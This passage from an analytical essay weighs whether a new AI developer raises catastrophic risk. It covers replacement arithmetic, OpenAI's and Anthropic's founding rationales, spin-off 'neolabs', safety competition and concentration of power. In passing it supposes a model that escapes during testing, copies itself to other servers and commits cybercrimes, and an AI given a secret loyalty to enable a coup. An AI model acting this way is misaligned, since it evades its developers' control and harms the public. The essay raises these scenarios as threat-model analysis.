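An identical replacement has to arrive at the same time and be just as careful. Suppose that the risks in the earlier worked example build up evenly over ten years. The risk is 0.4% a year with the leader alone, or 4% in total, and 1.3% a year with the entrant present, or 13% in total. Now suppose that if the entrant had stayed out, an otherwise identical rival would certainly have entered two years later. Two years at 0.4% and eight at 1.3% come to 11.2%, so the entrant adds 1.8 percentage points of risk even though another developer was certain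 to take its place.

| If the entrant had stayed out | Total risk without it | Added by entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody else would have come | 4% | 9 points |
| An identical rival would have come at once | 13% | 0 points |
| An identical rival would have come two years later | 11.2% | 1.8 points |
| A more careless rival would have come two years later | 14.4% | −1.4 points |

In the bottom row, the leader and the careless rival together run a 1.7% risk each year. Entry breaks even at about 1.5%, so a fairly small difference in care can offset a two-year head start.

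The calculation assumes that the technology is already dangerous when the entrant arrives. Two extra years of programs like OpenAI's early ones for playing the video game Dota would add no risk of catastrophe. But an early entrant can still do harm by making dangerous systems arrive sooner. If they arrive one year sooner, and another year of safety research would have removed a tenth of the 13% risk, the entrant adds 1.3 percentage points, even if an identical rival would have joined long before the dangerous period began.

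### Why OpenAI's founders wanted a rival to Google

The founding of OpenAI is a good test of the argument because a lawsuit between two of its founders made their private reasoning public. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. "If it's going to happen anyway," he added, someone other than Google should do it first. Google already owned DeepMind. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the roughly 50 best researchers and hold the technology through a non-profit, according to the messages in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

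Musk's worry was more personal. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that, according to his colleagues, he feared Demis Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". OpenAI (2015) made a milder case in public, saying that the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest, and that it hoped to become one. It also said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents.

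Altman's email resembles the replacement argument but lacks a step. He expected Google to build powerful AI if nobody else did. That would make the leader's risk unavoidable, but a second developer would still add risk unless another challenger to Google would have entered anyway. Altman mentions no such challenger in the email.

If another developer would have challenged Google anyway, OpenAI's launch deserves less credit for the benefits as well as less blame for the harms. A defender of the launch can't give OpenAI full credit for ending Google's dominance and then excuse the resulting race on the grounds that someone else would have started it.

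The founders feared one company or person controlling AI more than an accident that would hurt everyone, including the company. A rival developer is an obvious remedy for concentrated power, but it helps against accidents only if AI systems of similar strength can restrain each other. Greg Brockman, another founder, suggested in 2016 that they could, writing that many agents of about equal ability might keep any one bad actor in check.

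### What the critics objected to

Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He said its founders had ruined a "nascent spirit of cooperation". Readers asked for more detail on how that cooperation had broken down, and one doubted that it would have had good prospects over the following six years even without OpenAI. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore open to a replacement argument too, since another quarrel might have ended the cooperation a little later.

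Hoffman (2017) argues in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that DeepMind's comfortable lead would have let it stop and check its work if it came close to something dangerous, and that it lost this freedom once OpenAI became a credible competitor. Hoffman argues that this holds however dangerous DeepMind was to begin with. Mutual distrust could make things worse, because a team that sees its rival skipping precautions may decide that its own hurried system would be safer than the rival's, and rush too.

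Hoffman thought it more likely at the time that neither lab's work was leading to superintelligence. In that case, he objected, OpenAI would be drawing money and attention away from research on long-term safety. The funder Open Philanthropy had just given OpenAI its largest grant ever, more than its recent grants to four safety organisations combined. Now that OpenAI's models are among the most capable in the world, this objection is weaker and the one about DeepMind's lost lead is stronger.

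Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander had raised a different problem in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Good's best hope is that the most talented researchers will join the careful side. But if Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download the work and skip the testing, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace. Alexander accepted that openness would prevent a monopoly if AI progressed slowly and was easy to control, but he thought OpenAI was betting too much on both conditions.

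This is compatible with Gan's finding that full publication would slow a race, because Gan keeps the number of labs fixed, while Alexander worries that publication lets more people in. When a correspondent sent Musk the essay, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment.

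The two critics disagree about the state of AI development in 2015. Hoffman describes a single leader with time to spare. Alexander had the impression, from talking to people in the field, that several teams were already rushing forward, so OpenAI looked to him like "an act of desperation". If Alexander was right, OpenAI's arrival changed less because the race had already started. Musk's emails fit Hoffman's account better, since he warned his colleagues that without the best people in the world they would "get whipped by Deepmind".

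### Whether a comparable rival was coming

Lack of money would not have kept another challenger out. OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but Fortune (2024), citing OpenAI, reports that the company raised less than $45 million from Musk and somewhat over $90 million from other donors as a non-profit. In July 2017 it had 55 staff and 600 GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Sutskever estimated that expanding to 5,000 GPUs would cost $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. He also estimated that Facebook's AI lab already had 15,000 to 20,000 GPUs and Google Brain about 100,000.

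Several companies could have paid such sums many times over. Fortune (2015) reported that much of the research was already happening at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu. In 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, so at least one of them was willing to support a challenger to Google.

Talent was scarcer. OpenAI first offered its founding team salaries of $175,000, then added $100,000 the day after the launch because it had heard that DeepMind was preparing huge counteroffers. Even that was low for the field. Facebook had verbally offered one founding member, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. People seem to have accepted less partly because they believed in the mission, which an ordinary start-up would have found hard to copy. Without OpenAI, many of them would probably have worked at Google or Facebook, strengthening the leader or an existing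 competitor.

Companies often published their research, so a newcomer could use established developers' methods, and they could use the newcomer's. Sutskever told Musk in 2017 that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated figures to run and jump. He also believed that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been right all along and needed faster hardware to work. On that view, anyone with enough chips would have made the same progress. OpenAI may still have sped up that progress. One LessWrong commenter argued that it made public both the techniques behind its GPT models and the scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size. The commenter accepted that this knowledge would presumably have come out eventually, but thought OpenAI had released it sooner and drawn in new competitors.

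The record since then gives reason to doubt predictions that a field has closed. Radical Ventures, an investor in AI companies, counts more than 40 new research labs that raised a total of $40 billion in the three years after ChatGPT. It recalls that the frontier had looked settled after ChatGPT because the capital requirements seemed too large for start-ups and a few firms had most of the talent. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a lower count from The Economist of 29 labs and $23 billion in two years.

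Some of this money comes from suppliers. Palazzolo reports in *Why Nvidia Keeps Backing Would-Be Competitors to OpenAI* that Nvidia put $800 million into a $2 billion funding round for the start-up Reflection AI. Nvidia sells chips, so it has an interest in having more customers for them.

But the rush of the 2020s is weak evidence about *r* in 2015, because OpenAI helped to cause it. According to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*, investors are looking for "the next OpenAI". They might have been slower to fund research labs without products if no such lab had become one of the world's most valuable start-ups.

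On this evidence, even without OpenAI, DeepMind would very probably have faced a well-funded competitor within a few years, most likely inside a large technology company. It is much less certain that an independent lab would have set out in 2015 to build AGI. If this is right, OpenAI added to the risk mainly by starting the race sooner and through what its success led others to do.

### Labs that produce more labs

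People have left AI companies to start their own labs. Erik Meijer, a former Meta engineer, told Fortune (2024) that people left Google to found OpenAI and Cohere. Anthropic came next, in his account, and its founders had worked at OpenAI. Musk founded xAI after leaving OpenAI.

The writer Sebastian Mallaby tells Persuasion that the early talks between Musk and Altman were about being safer than DeepMind, "like a competitive safety thing". A lab can therefore gain a rival by alarming outsiders, as well as by losing staff who go on to found one.

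In *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, Kahn (2026) describes a newer generation, the "neolabs", many of them started by veterans of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The examples below also draw on reports by Fortune (2026), TechCentral.ie, in.gr (*Στελέχη των Big Tech «φεύγουν» και ιδρύουν startups*, 2026), The Information and UA.News (*Startup co-founded by Google’s former chief scientist raises $1.2 billion*).

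| New lab | Where founders had worked | Reported funding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI | $8 billion |
| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | $2 billion |
| Reflection AI | Google DeepMind | $2 billion in one round |
| Periodic Labs | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | $300 million at launch |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Google DeepMind | $1.1 billion |
| AMI Labs | Meta | $1 billion |
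| Discovery Loop | Google | $1.2 billion |
| Mirendil | Anthropic | In talks for $175 million |

The line from Google through OpenAI and Anthropic to Mirendil already runs to four generations.

Such descendants can change whether the strong claim holds for an entrant. In the earlier example with a two-thirds chance of replacement, the entrant added 3 expected points of risk, less than the 4% risk of the leader alone. Suppose that some of its staff later start another lab, and that this adds 2 expected points after allowing for the chance that they would have founded a similar lab if they had worked elsewhere. The original entry then added 5 expected points, which is more than the leader's 4, so the strong claim holds.

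Most of the new labs shouldn't count at full weight, though. Fewer than 35% of those in The Economist's count had released a commercial product, and few have shown a model near the frontier. Some may not last. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) recounts that Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder in a year to leave Thinking Machines and was reported days later to be returning to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) contrasts that lab's troubles with the progress of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two young Chinese companies. Neither is a spin-off from an American lab, so frontier competitors can also come from elsewhere.

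Researchers have also left Google to start companies, which limits how many of the companies founded by former OpenAI staff can be attributed to OpenAI. David Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable, and Jeff Dean left Google after 27 years to start Discovery Loop. Ambitious researchers leave large companies in many industries, and some of OpenAI's staff would surely have left Google if they had worked there instead.

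### Splitting a lab or adding one

When staff leave to found a competitor, the number of labs rises by one but the number of researchers stays the same. This should slow progress at first, unlike an entrant that brings new people and computers into the field. If four times the research compute only doubles a lab's pace, as Gan assumes, then a lab that splits into equal halves leaves each advancing at about 71% of the old speed. To regain that speed, each half has to double the share of its compute that goes to capability research, and competition gives it a reason to try.

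*Is there an analysis of the common consideration*, a question posted on LessWrong, suggests that the effect of competition depends on what kind of progress is still needed. Competition probably speeds up straightforward engineering, such as building larger versions of existing models, but may slow the accidental discoveries that lead to a new approach. A split would then be more dangerous if scaling alone is enough to reach very powerful AI than if the field still needs a breakthrough.

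Departures can also set back the lab people leave. Axios notes that frequent moves interrupt projects and break up teams that rely on trust and shared knowledge. In *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*, Kahn (2026) reported in June that the company's models no longer topped leaderboards and that its releases lagged behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. But some of its best-known researchers had gone to those two rivals, which therefore gained part of what DeepMind lost.

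After a lab splits, the two resulting labs usually soon have more resources between them than the original had. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion within months of Silver's departure, and the parent company can hire replacements, which leaves two well-funded labs. A new lab can also recruit a few researchers from each of several parents. Periodic Labs drew more than 20 from Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other large projects, according to OODA Loop.

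Rivals that used to be colleagues may be less hostile. Alphabet, Google's parent company, invested in Discovery Loop and would share in its success. In the Armstrong model, that lowers the enmity between them, so Google has less reason to cut safety to win. But personal quarrels can turn former partners into bitter opponents, as in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman.

The reason for the split also affects how much risk the new lab adds. Investors quoted by in.gr say that commercial pressure at the big labs leaves researchers less room to explore alternatives to today's language models. Silver, for instance, is pursuing reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. A lab founded to try a different method is less likely to share its parent's hidden faults, so by the earlier arithmetic for shared causes, it adds more risk than an equally fallible copy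 of its parent would.

Whatever the reason, a split adds another lab that has to agree before the whole field can slow down. If each lab independently has an 80% chance of keeping to a pact, the chance that all of them keep it is 64% with two labs and 51% with three. An entrant that joins because "the race will go on anyway" overlooks this added risk. It also assumes the other labs will stay in the race, although some might later fail, merge or accept limits.

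### "If I don't, someone else will"

The claim that another developer would have entered anyway often serves as a moral defence. Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, treats this kind of defence as one of a family of arguments that a single person's act is too insignificant to matter. Glover observes that most people are reluctant to take the argument very seriously, yet it is hard to refute, especially for anyone who judges actions only by the difference they make.

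The best-known objection to that way of judging comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. In 1973 he imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a keener scientist will take the job and advance the work faster. Williams thought that George could still have good reason to refuse, because people are responsible for their own actions in a way that they are not for other people's. On this view, a founder may be wrong to start a dangerous lab even when *r* is 1 and the counterfactual risk is zero.

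Someone who cares only about consequences can answer that refusing may influence other people. Glover writes that "acts of moral independence" help create a climate with less social pressure. For AI labs, this means that *r* isn't fixed. Suppose each of ten other groups has an independent 10% chance of starting a similar lab. The chance that at least one does is 65%. If a well-known researcher's public refusal halves each group's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one starts a lab falls to 40%.

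## Whether a more careful competitor can lower the risk

In the second of the pacing essays, Amodei writes that by operating responsibly, Anthropic could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company didn't exist. This goes further than arguing that someone else would have entered anyway, which is only a claim to have done little harm. If he is right, Anthropic's counterfactual risk would be negative, which requires it to remove more risk from other developers than it adds through its own systems and the pressure it puts on rivals.

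A more careful second developer might lower the risk if rivals copy its safety practices, or if it wins the race in place of a more careless developer. It might also stop a single company from gaining unchecked power. That benefit needs to be counted separately from a lower risk of catastrophe, because whoever held such power would gain from it, while a catastrophe would harm everyone.

### Anthropic's reasons for building frontier systems

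Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted a company that put safety first from the start, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*. Their main premise, set out in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), is that safety researchers need access to the most capable models. Large models behave differently from small ones, sometimes in sudden and unpredictable ways, and the worst dangers may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge the answer. If future models are very dangerous, researchers will probably need those models to prove it.

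Anthropic admitted that this created a difficult trade-off, since building such models could speed up the technology it feared. It said it generally did not publish research that made AI more capable. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. It also planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond certain capability thresholds only if it could meet safety standards.

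These are good reasons for safety researchers to work with frontier models, but researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind could already do that. The case for a new company also depends on the claim that the work needs an institution willing to put safety first and that the existing ones would not do so. Matuschak, in notes titled *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, found two gaps in the argument. It leaves out the strong incentives to speed up that Anthropic's founders, funders and staff would have, and it gives no reason why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work.

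Amodei answers the second objection with the "Race to the Top", in which AI companies compete on safety. The aim is to show that responsible practices are possible and let market-like forces push the rest of the industry to adopt them. Amodei denies that the "Race to the Top" means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

### Standards that rivals copy

Amodei describes how this works in hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei is well placed to see this but has an obvious interest in the story and gives no figures. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice to show that they would fit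 in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate its importance.

The clearest recent example of one developer's safety commitment influencing a competitor is Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic offered them desks, badges, company computers and the right to publish findings without its editorial control. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) noted that no other lab had done this. Within days, Altman promised the same access at OpenAI. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes his promise as directly mirroring Amodei's proposal, and the order of events strongly suggests that Anthropic influenced OpenAI.

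Rivals have been less willing to copy restraint that costs them a sale. In February 2026 Anthropic opposed the Pentagon's use of AI for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Trump administration cut ties with the company. Murgia recounts in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours and Google followed. OpenAI said it had negotiated its own safeguards, but the government could still replace a supplier that refused.

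Anthropic also can't take credit for every safety measure at a rival, since some would presumably exist without it. OpenAI published its perplexity figures without any assurance that others would do the same. In late September, OpenAI held back a new model that had done badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). In July, 1,224 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for pacing AI research. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

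Suppose that every developer, including the entrant, is equally dangerous and that the accidents are mutually exclusive, as in the earlier worked example. Suppose also that the entrant introduces a practice that everyone adopts and that nobody would have adopted otherwise. The table shows how much the practice would have to cut each developer's risk to exactly offset the effect of entry.

| Developers already in the field | Cut needed if competition adds no risk | Cut needed if competition first raises each developer's risk by a quarter |
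| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 50% | 60% |
| Two | 33% | 47% |
| Four | 20% | 36% |

A second developer therefore has to more than halve the danger at both companies before its arrival makes the world safer. A fifth developer has an easier task, because there are more companies to improve and its own systems are a smaller part of the total. Anthropic was not the second company in its field, so the argument from standards is stronger for its founding in 2021 than for OpenAI's in 2015.

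The last column's penalty depends partly on whether the entrant has to be at the front to have influence. Amodei concedes that a company can pull others upward more forcefully when it leads, and that being ahead also speeds up the field, but he adds that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz replies that a company could then pursue safety from second place without inducing others to race to superintelligence. Anthropic has not always sounded open to that. After the White House Accord, it commented that "you can't do safety from second place", according to a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

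### Which accidents customers punish

Competition can make products safer even when companies are motivated only by profit, because customers who might be hurt by a product will pay more for a safer one or buy from someone else. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews the economics of this effect. When competing products are close substitutes, firms may even take more care than is socially efficient, because a small advantage in safety wins many customers from a rival.

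This is a real argument for a second AI developer. A business that loses data because of a faulty coding agent can switch to another supplier only if one exists. But the customer also has to be able to tell which product is safer. The less customers can see of a product's safety, the further the developer's care tends to fall below the efficient level. Reputation can partly make up for missing information, but less so as competition increases. More competitors also mean fewer sales for each, and so less revenue to cover the fixed cost of safety research.

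The effect is much weaker when the victims are not customers. Trout gives the example of a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes. Nobody has bought the model yet, and the victims can't protect themselves by choosing a competitor's product. They can sue, but nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone, and even after a smaller one a company can't pay out more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, it would pay for at most a tenth of it.

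Because disasters are rare, customers can also learn almost nothing about which lab is safer from ten years without a disaster. A lab with a 1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a lab ten times as safe has a 99% chance.

To fill this gap, Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, proposes that leading developers be required to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a specialised insurer they jointly own. Premiums would make a company pay for some of the danger before any disaster. An insurer would still have to work out which lab was safer, with the same lack of past catastrophes to learn from.

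The recruiting mechanism that Amodei describes could help here, since AI researchers understand the hidden risks better than ordinary customers do. It works best for practices that a candidate can see from outside, such as publishing research and using independent evaluators. A candidate may not know that a company stopped a dangerous training run in the middle of a race.

### Winning in place of a less careful developer

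The argument that a careful company should win is strongest when a catastrophe can come only from the winner's system. Suppose a lone leader has a 10% chance of causing one, and a more careful entrant, with a 4% chance, joins the race with even odds of winning. If neither changes its behaviour, the total risk falls to 7%. But if competition raises the leader's chance to 14% and the entrant's to 6%, the total risk returns to 10%, even though the entrant is still less than half as dangerous as the leader.

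If either system can cause a disaster whether or not it comes first, the entrant adds its 4% risk to the leader's 10%. Winning then helps only if the winner can protect against the loser's system. Amodei thinks well-built AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. That may be true of attacks on computer systems, where defenders can fix weaknesses before an attacker finds them. Nobody has tested the idea against a powerful AI that has escaped its developer's control.

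Amodei applied a version of the argument to countries in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, where he worried that nothing would stop the United States and China from both pushing the technology forward if they were evenly matched. According to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, he proposed using export controls to keep a two-year lead over China and spending part of that lead on safeguards. Hoffman made the same point about DeepMind's comfortable lead before OpenAI. If a wide lead makes a careful country safer, it should do the same for a careful company, and each new lab that catches up reduces that safety. The case for entry therefore depends on the existing leader being careless enough to waste its lead.

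Lowering the risk also requires the entrant to stay careful when caution could make it lose the race. Amodei's evidence that Anthropic does so includes its support for SB 53, a California AI safety law, its strict filtering of dangerous biological requests, and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Anthropic also held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's estimate that the delay likely gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

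Calvin's complaints include deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and Anthropic's removal of its promise to slow down alone if it could not show its models were safe. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices on Amodei's list were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

Anthropic's filing for investors supports both accounts. In it, the company warned that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to build AI that improves itself, based on the claim that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals. Evaluators from the non-profit METR, whom Anthropic let in, estimated that it was improving its models on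 well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

None of this gives a reliable figure for how much safer Anthropic is than OpenAI. Amodei describes the incidents at Anthropic as similar to the Hugging Face attack but less severe. A modest difference in care would justify a second developer's entry only if competition raised the risk very little.

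### When being careful becomes a reason to race

Two former employees think that Anthropic's belief in its own caution has made it race harder. One of them, Jacob Coxon, resigned publicly in September 2026 after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed how much was at stake for civilisation. He thought that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would act as responsibly. Coxon urged other researchers not to carry on just because "it's happening anyway".

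Kim notes in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Coxon left before receiving stock options. That makes Coxon's warning harder to dismiss as self-interested, although Coxon could still be wrong about the risk.

Two senior colleagues confirmed parts of the account. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

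Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment, but Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, quotes an earlier statement that the company was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Amodei's first pacing essay appeared days after the resignation and did not mention Coxon. Infobae reads the essay as agreeing with Coxon's diagnosis but making any real slowdown depend on other companies. Anthropic has since postponed its next pretraining run on its own, which weakens that criticism somewhat, although Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original schedule and can't check the delay.

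*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) explains how good intentions could produce the race that Coxon describes. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing the letter. It says that Anthropic selects for altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. But anyone who believes that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. Compromises on safety then become easier to justify, and decisions that might make the company fall behind require very strong reasons.

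A lab that believes it is more careful than its competitor can conclude that cutting safety tests to win would lower the total risk, even when it would raise it. Suppose two labs each have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe if they win, but each believes the other's chance is 10%. With even odds of winning, each lab estimates the total risk at 7%. Either lab can raise its odds of winning to 75% by cutting some tests, which would raise its own risk to 5%. By its own estimate, the total risk would then fall to 6.25%, so cutting the tests looks like the responsible choice. If both labs reason this way and cut their tests, the odds return to even and the true risk rises from 4% to 5%.

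Zarkesh sees this pattern in Anthropic's history. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress toward self-improving AI as desirable. *Core views on AI safety* gives this account some support, since Anthropic said there that it did not wish to speed up capabilities progress. *What could be more topical on the EAF* adds that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models, but that it later released models it described as advancing the frontier.

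The letter's second criticism is that Anthropic has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors. If it pushes the frontier because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead, then a kinder view of them makes its own work harder to defend. Zarkesh felt this incentive too. People who see themselves as altruists are very uncomfortable considering that their work may be harmful, and that possibility became harder to dismiss as OpenAI and others came to share Anthropic's concerns. Zarkesh did not fully recognise this motivated reasoning until after leaving.

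Distrust matters most when companies try to slow down together. Zarkesh calls OpenAI's publication of its perplexity figures "a true olive branch", but acknowledges that OpenAI may favour a perplexity-based limit because it suits its competitive position. Every limit has flaws, so a company that distrusts its rivals will always find a reasonable objection and may not notice that the objection also serves its own interests. Even with outside evaluators, each lab will have to trust the others to follow the spirit of an agreement. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, Zarkesh also thought that Amodei's second essay dismissed OpenAI's disclosure in a single sentence. Zarkesh thought it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people you want to influence, and in the letter urges Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking to each other.

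In the letter, Zarkesh credits Anthropic with valuable alignment research, precedents for transparency, work on regulation and real sacrifices, including the recent delay, but finds the company's net effect hard to justify. Zarkesh argues that Anthropic itself pushed the frontier, pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI, and helped Chinese developers, who can train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models (distillation).

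The letter is strong evidence of how people inside Anthropic reason, but weaker evidence that this reasoning caused the change in strategy. Anthropic needed more and more money and computing power to stay near the frontier, and that alone could have produced the same change. The letter also doesn't prove that distrust of OpenAI was mistaken, and Zarkesh grants that the distrust has historical causes. But the letter does establish a problem with using a company's good intentions as evidence that its entry lowered the risk, because those intentions can also lead the company to take risks it would condemn in a rival.

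### A careful entrant with public money

An entrant that doesn't need to win might avoid this trap. UChicago Harris reports that in a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down as well. In the model, a government-sponsored project that puts safety ahead of speed can also improve the overall outcome, partly by encouraging private companies to be more cautious.

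A commercial entrant makes the race in this model riskier because it also wants the prize. A public project can have a different goal, and its funding doesn't depend on launching the next product before a rival does. It may also give private firms more reason to be careful. A firm gains little from its own caution if it expects a reckless competitor to cause a catastrophe anyway, but if a safe project has a real chance of finishing first, the firm might do well afterward and so has more to lose from a catastrophe.

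In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, however, such an entrant lowers the risk a great deal if it replaces a commercial competitor but hardly at all if it joins two of them. Two uninformed private teams face a 50% risk when μ = 1 and *e* = 1. Calculations from the model's rules show that if a public team that always takes every precaution joins them, the private teams keep their safety level at about 0.48, the public team wins less than 4% of the time, and the risk stays at about 50%. If the public team replaces one of the private teams instead, the remaining private team raises its safety level from 0.5 to 0.82, and the risk falls to about 12%.

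A public project therefore needs enough resources to be a serious contender, and its government must not interfere when it falls behind. The second condition may be harder to meet, because a government that regards AI as a contest with China could turn a cautious project into another racer. UChicago Harris mentions that Switzerland is advancing a similar model. A small neutral country may find it easier than a superpower to keep a promise of caution.

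Anthropic resembles the cautious entrant in some ways, but it sells products and now has public shareholders. Its promises can still slow competitors who believe them, which gives Anthropic another reason to let in outside evaluators.

### Competition as a check on power

Even if competition makes an accident more likely, it may prevent one group from using AI to rule everyone else. In an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar ask whether Western countries should combine their AGI projects into one. They find the answer very unclear, but their best guess is that combining the projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

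A lone project would have no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. Its leaders could more easily give an AI system a secret loyalty to a particular person or group. They would also have no commercial reason to sell their best systems, so the rest of society could fall far behind. A government has limited attention, so it would probably work more closely with one project than with several, leaving fewer independent centres of power. At the extreme, a small group could use the technology to carry out a coup and make its rule permanent.

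Lawmakers could try to prevent this by limiting the project's authority or by letting many companies sell services based on its model. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such rules would hold once the project became very powerful. Competing companies have to keep selling useful services to survive, but a monopoly's obligations last only as long as someone can enforce them.

Combining the projects would reduce racing among them, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can still compete and regulators could restrain the companies even if they stayed separate. Pooling Western computing power might widen the West's lead over China and leave more time to pause, or it might prompt China to centralise its own efforts and try harder to steal the technology. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend but would be a more tempting target.

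The Pentagon dispute complicates the idea that more developers mean more checks on power. Anthropic's refusal to accept certain military uses was less effective because OpenAI and Google were alternatives. Competition limited both what one company could demand of an elected government and what it could prevent that government from doing. People will disagree about which check was more important.

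Competitors also restrain each other only if they are close in capability. If AI systems are rapidly improving themselves, a company six months behind may be too weak to expose or resist the leader. But nearly level rivals have the most to gain from cutting corners, as in the Armstrong model, so a second developer can add the most risk when it is also most useful against concentrated power.

To decide whether the protection is worth the added risk, we have to compare different kinds of disaster. Suppose a second developer adds 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If a permanent dictatorship would be equally bad, the developer has to lower the chance of one by more than 5 points to do more good than harm. If a dictatorship would be half as bad, it has to lower the chance by more than 10 points. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, which they note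 is lower than many people's estimates. They acknowledge that a large enough risk of AI takeover could outweigh their concern about concentrated power.

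## What AI companies did when a rival appeared

Race models assume that a company afraid of losing will take fewer precautions, or leave less time for them. To find induced risk in the industry's record, a researcher has to show that a company changed its behaviour because of a rival and that the change made a catastrophe more likely. The rival's influence is often easy to show because executives talk openly about their competitors, but the added risk is much harder, since no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe and a company can release a product sooner without making it more dangerous.

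There is also no comparison group. DeepMind has had a rival since 2015, so nobody has seen how a lone developer would handle systems as capable as today's. The best substitute is to compare a company's conduct before and after a rival's move and ask what else might explain any difference.

### Google after ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google already had a similar system. It had announced LaMDA, a conversational language model, in May 2021, but had let the public try it only in narrow demonstrations. In December 2022, Google's managers were still telling staff that a chatbot's false statements could harm Google's reputation more than a start-up's.

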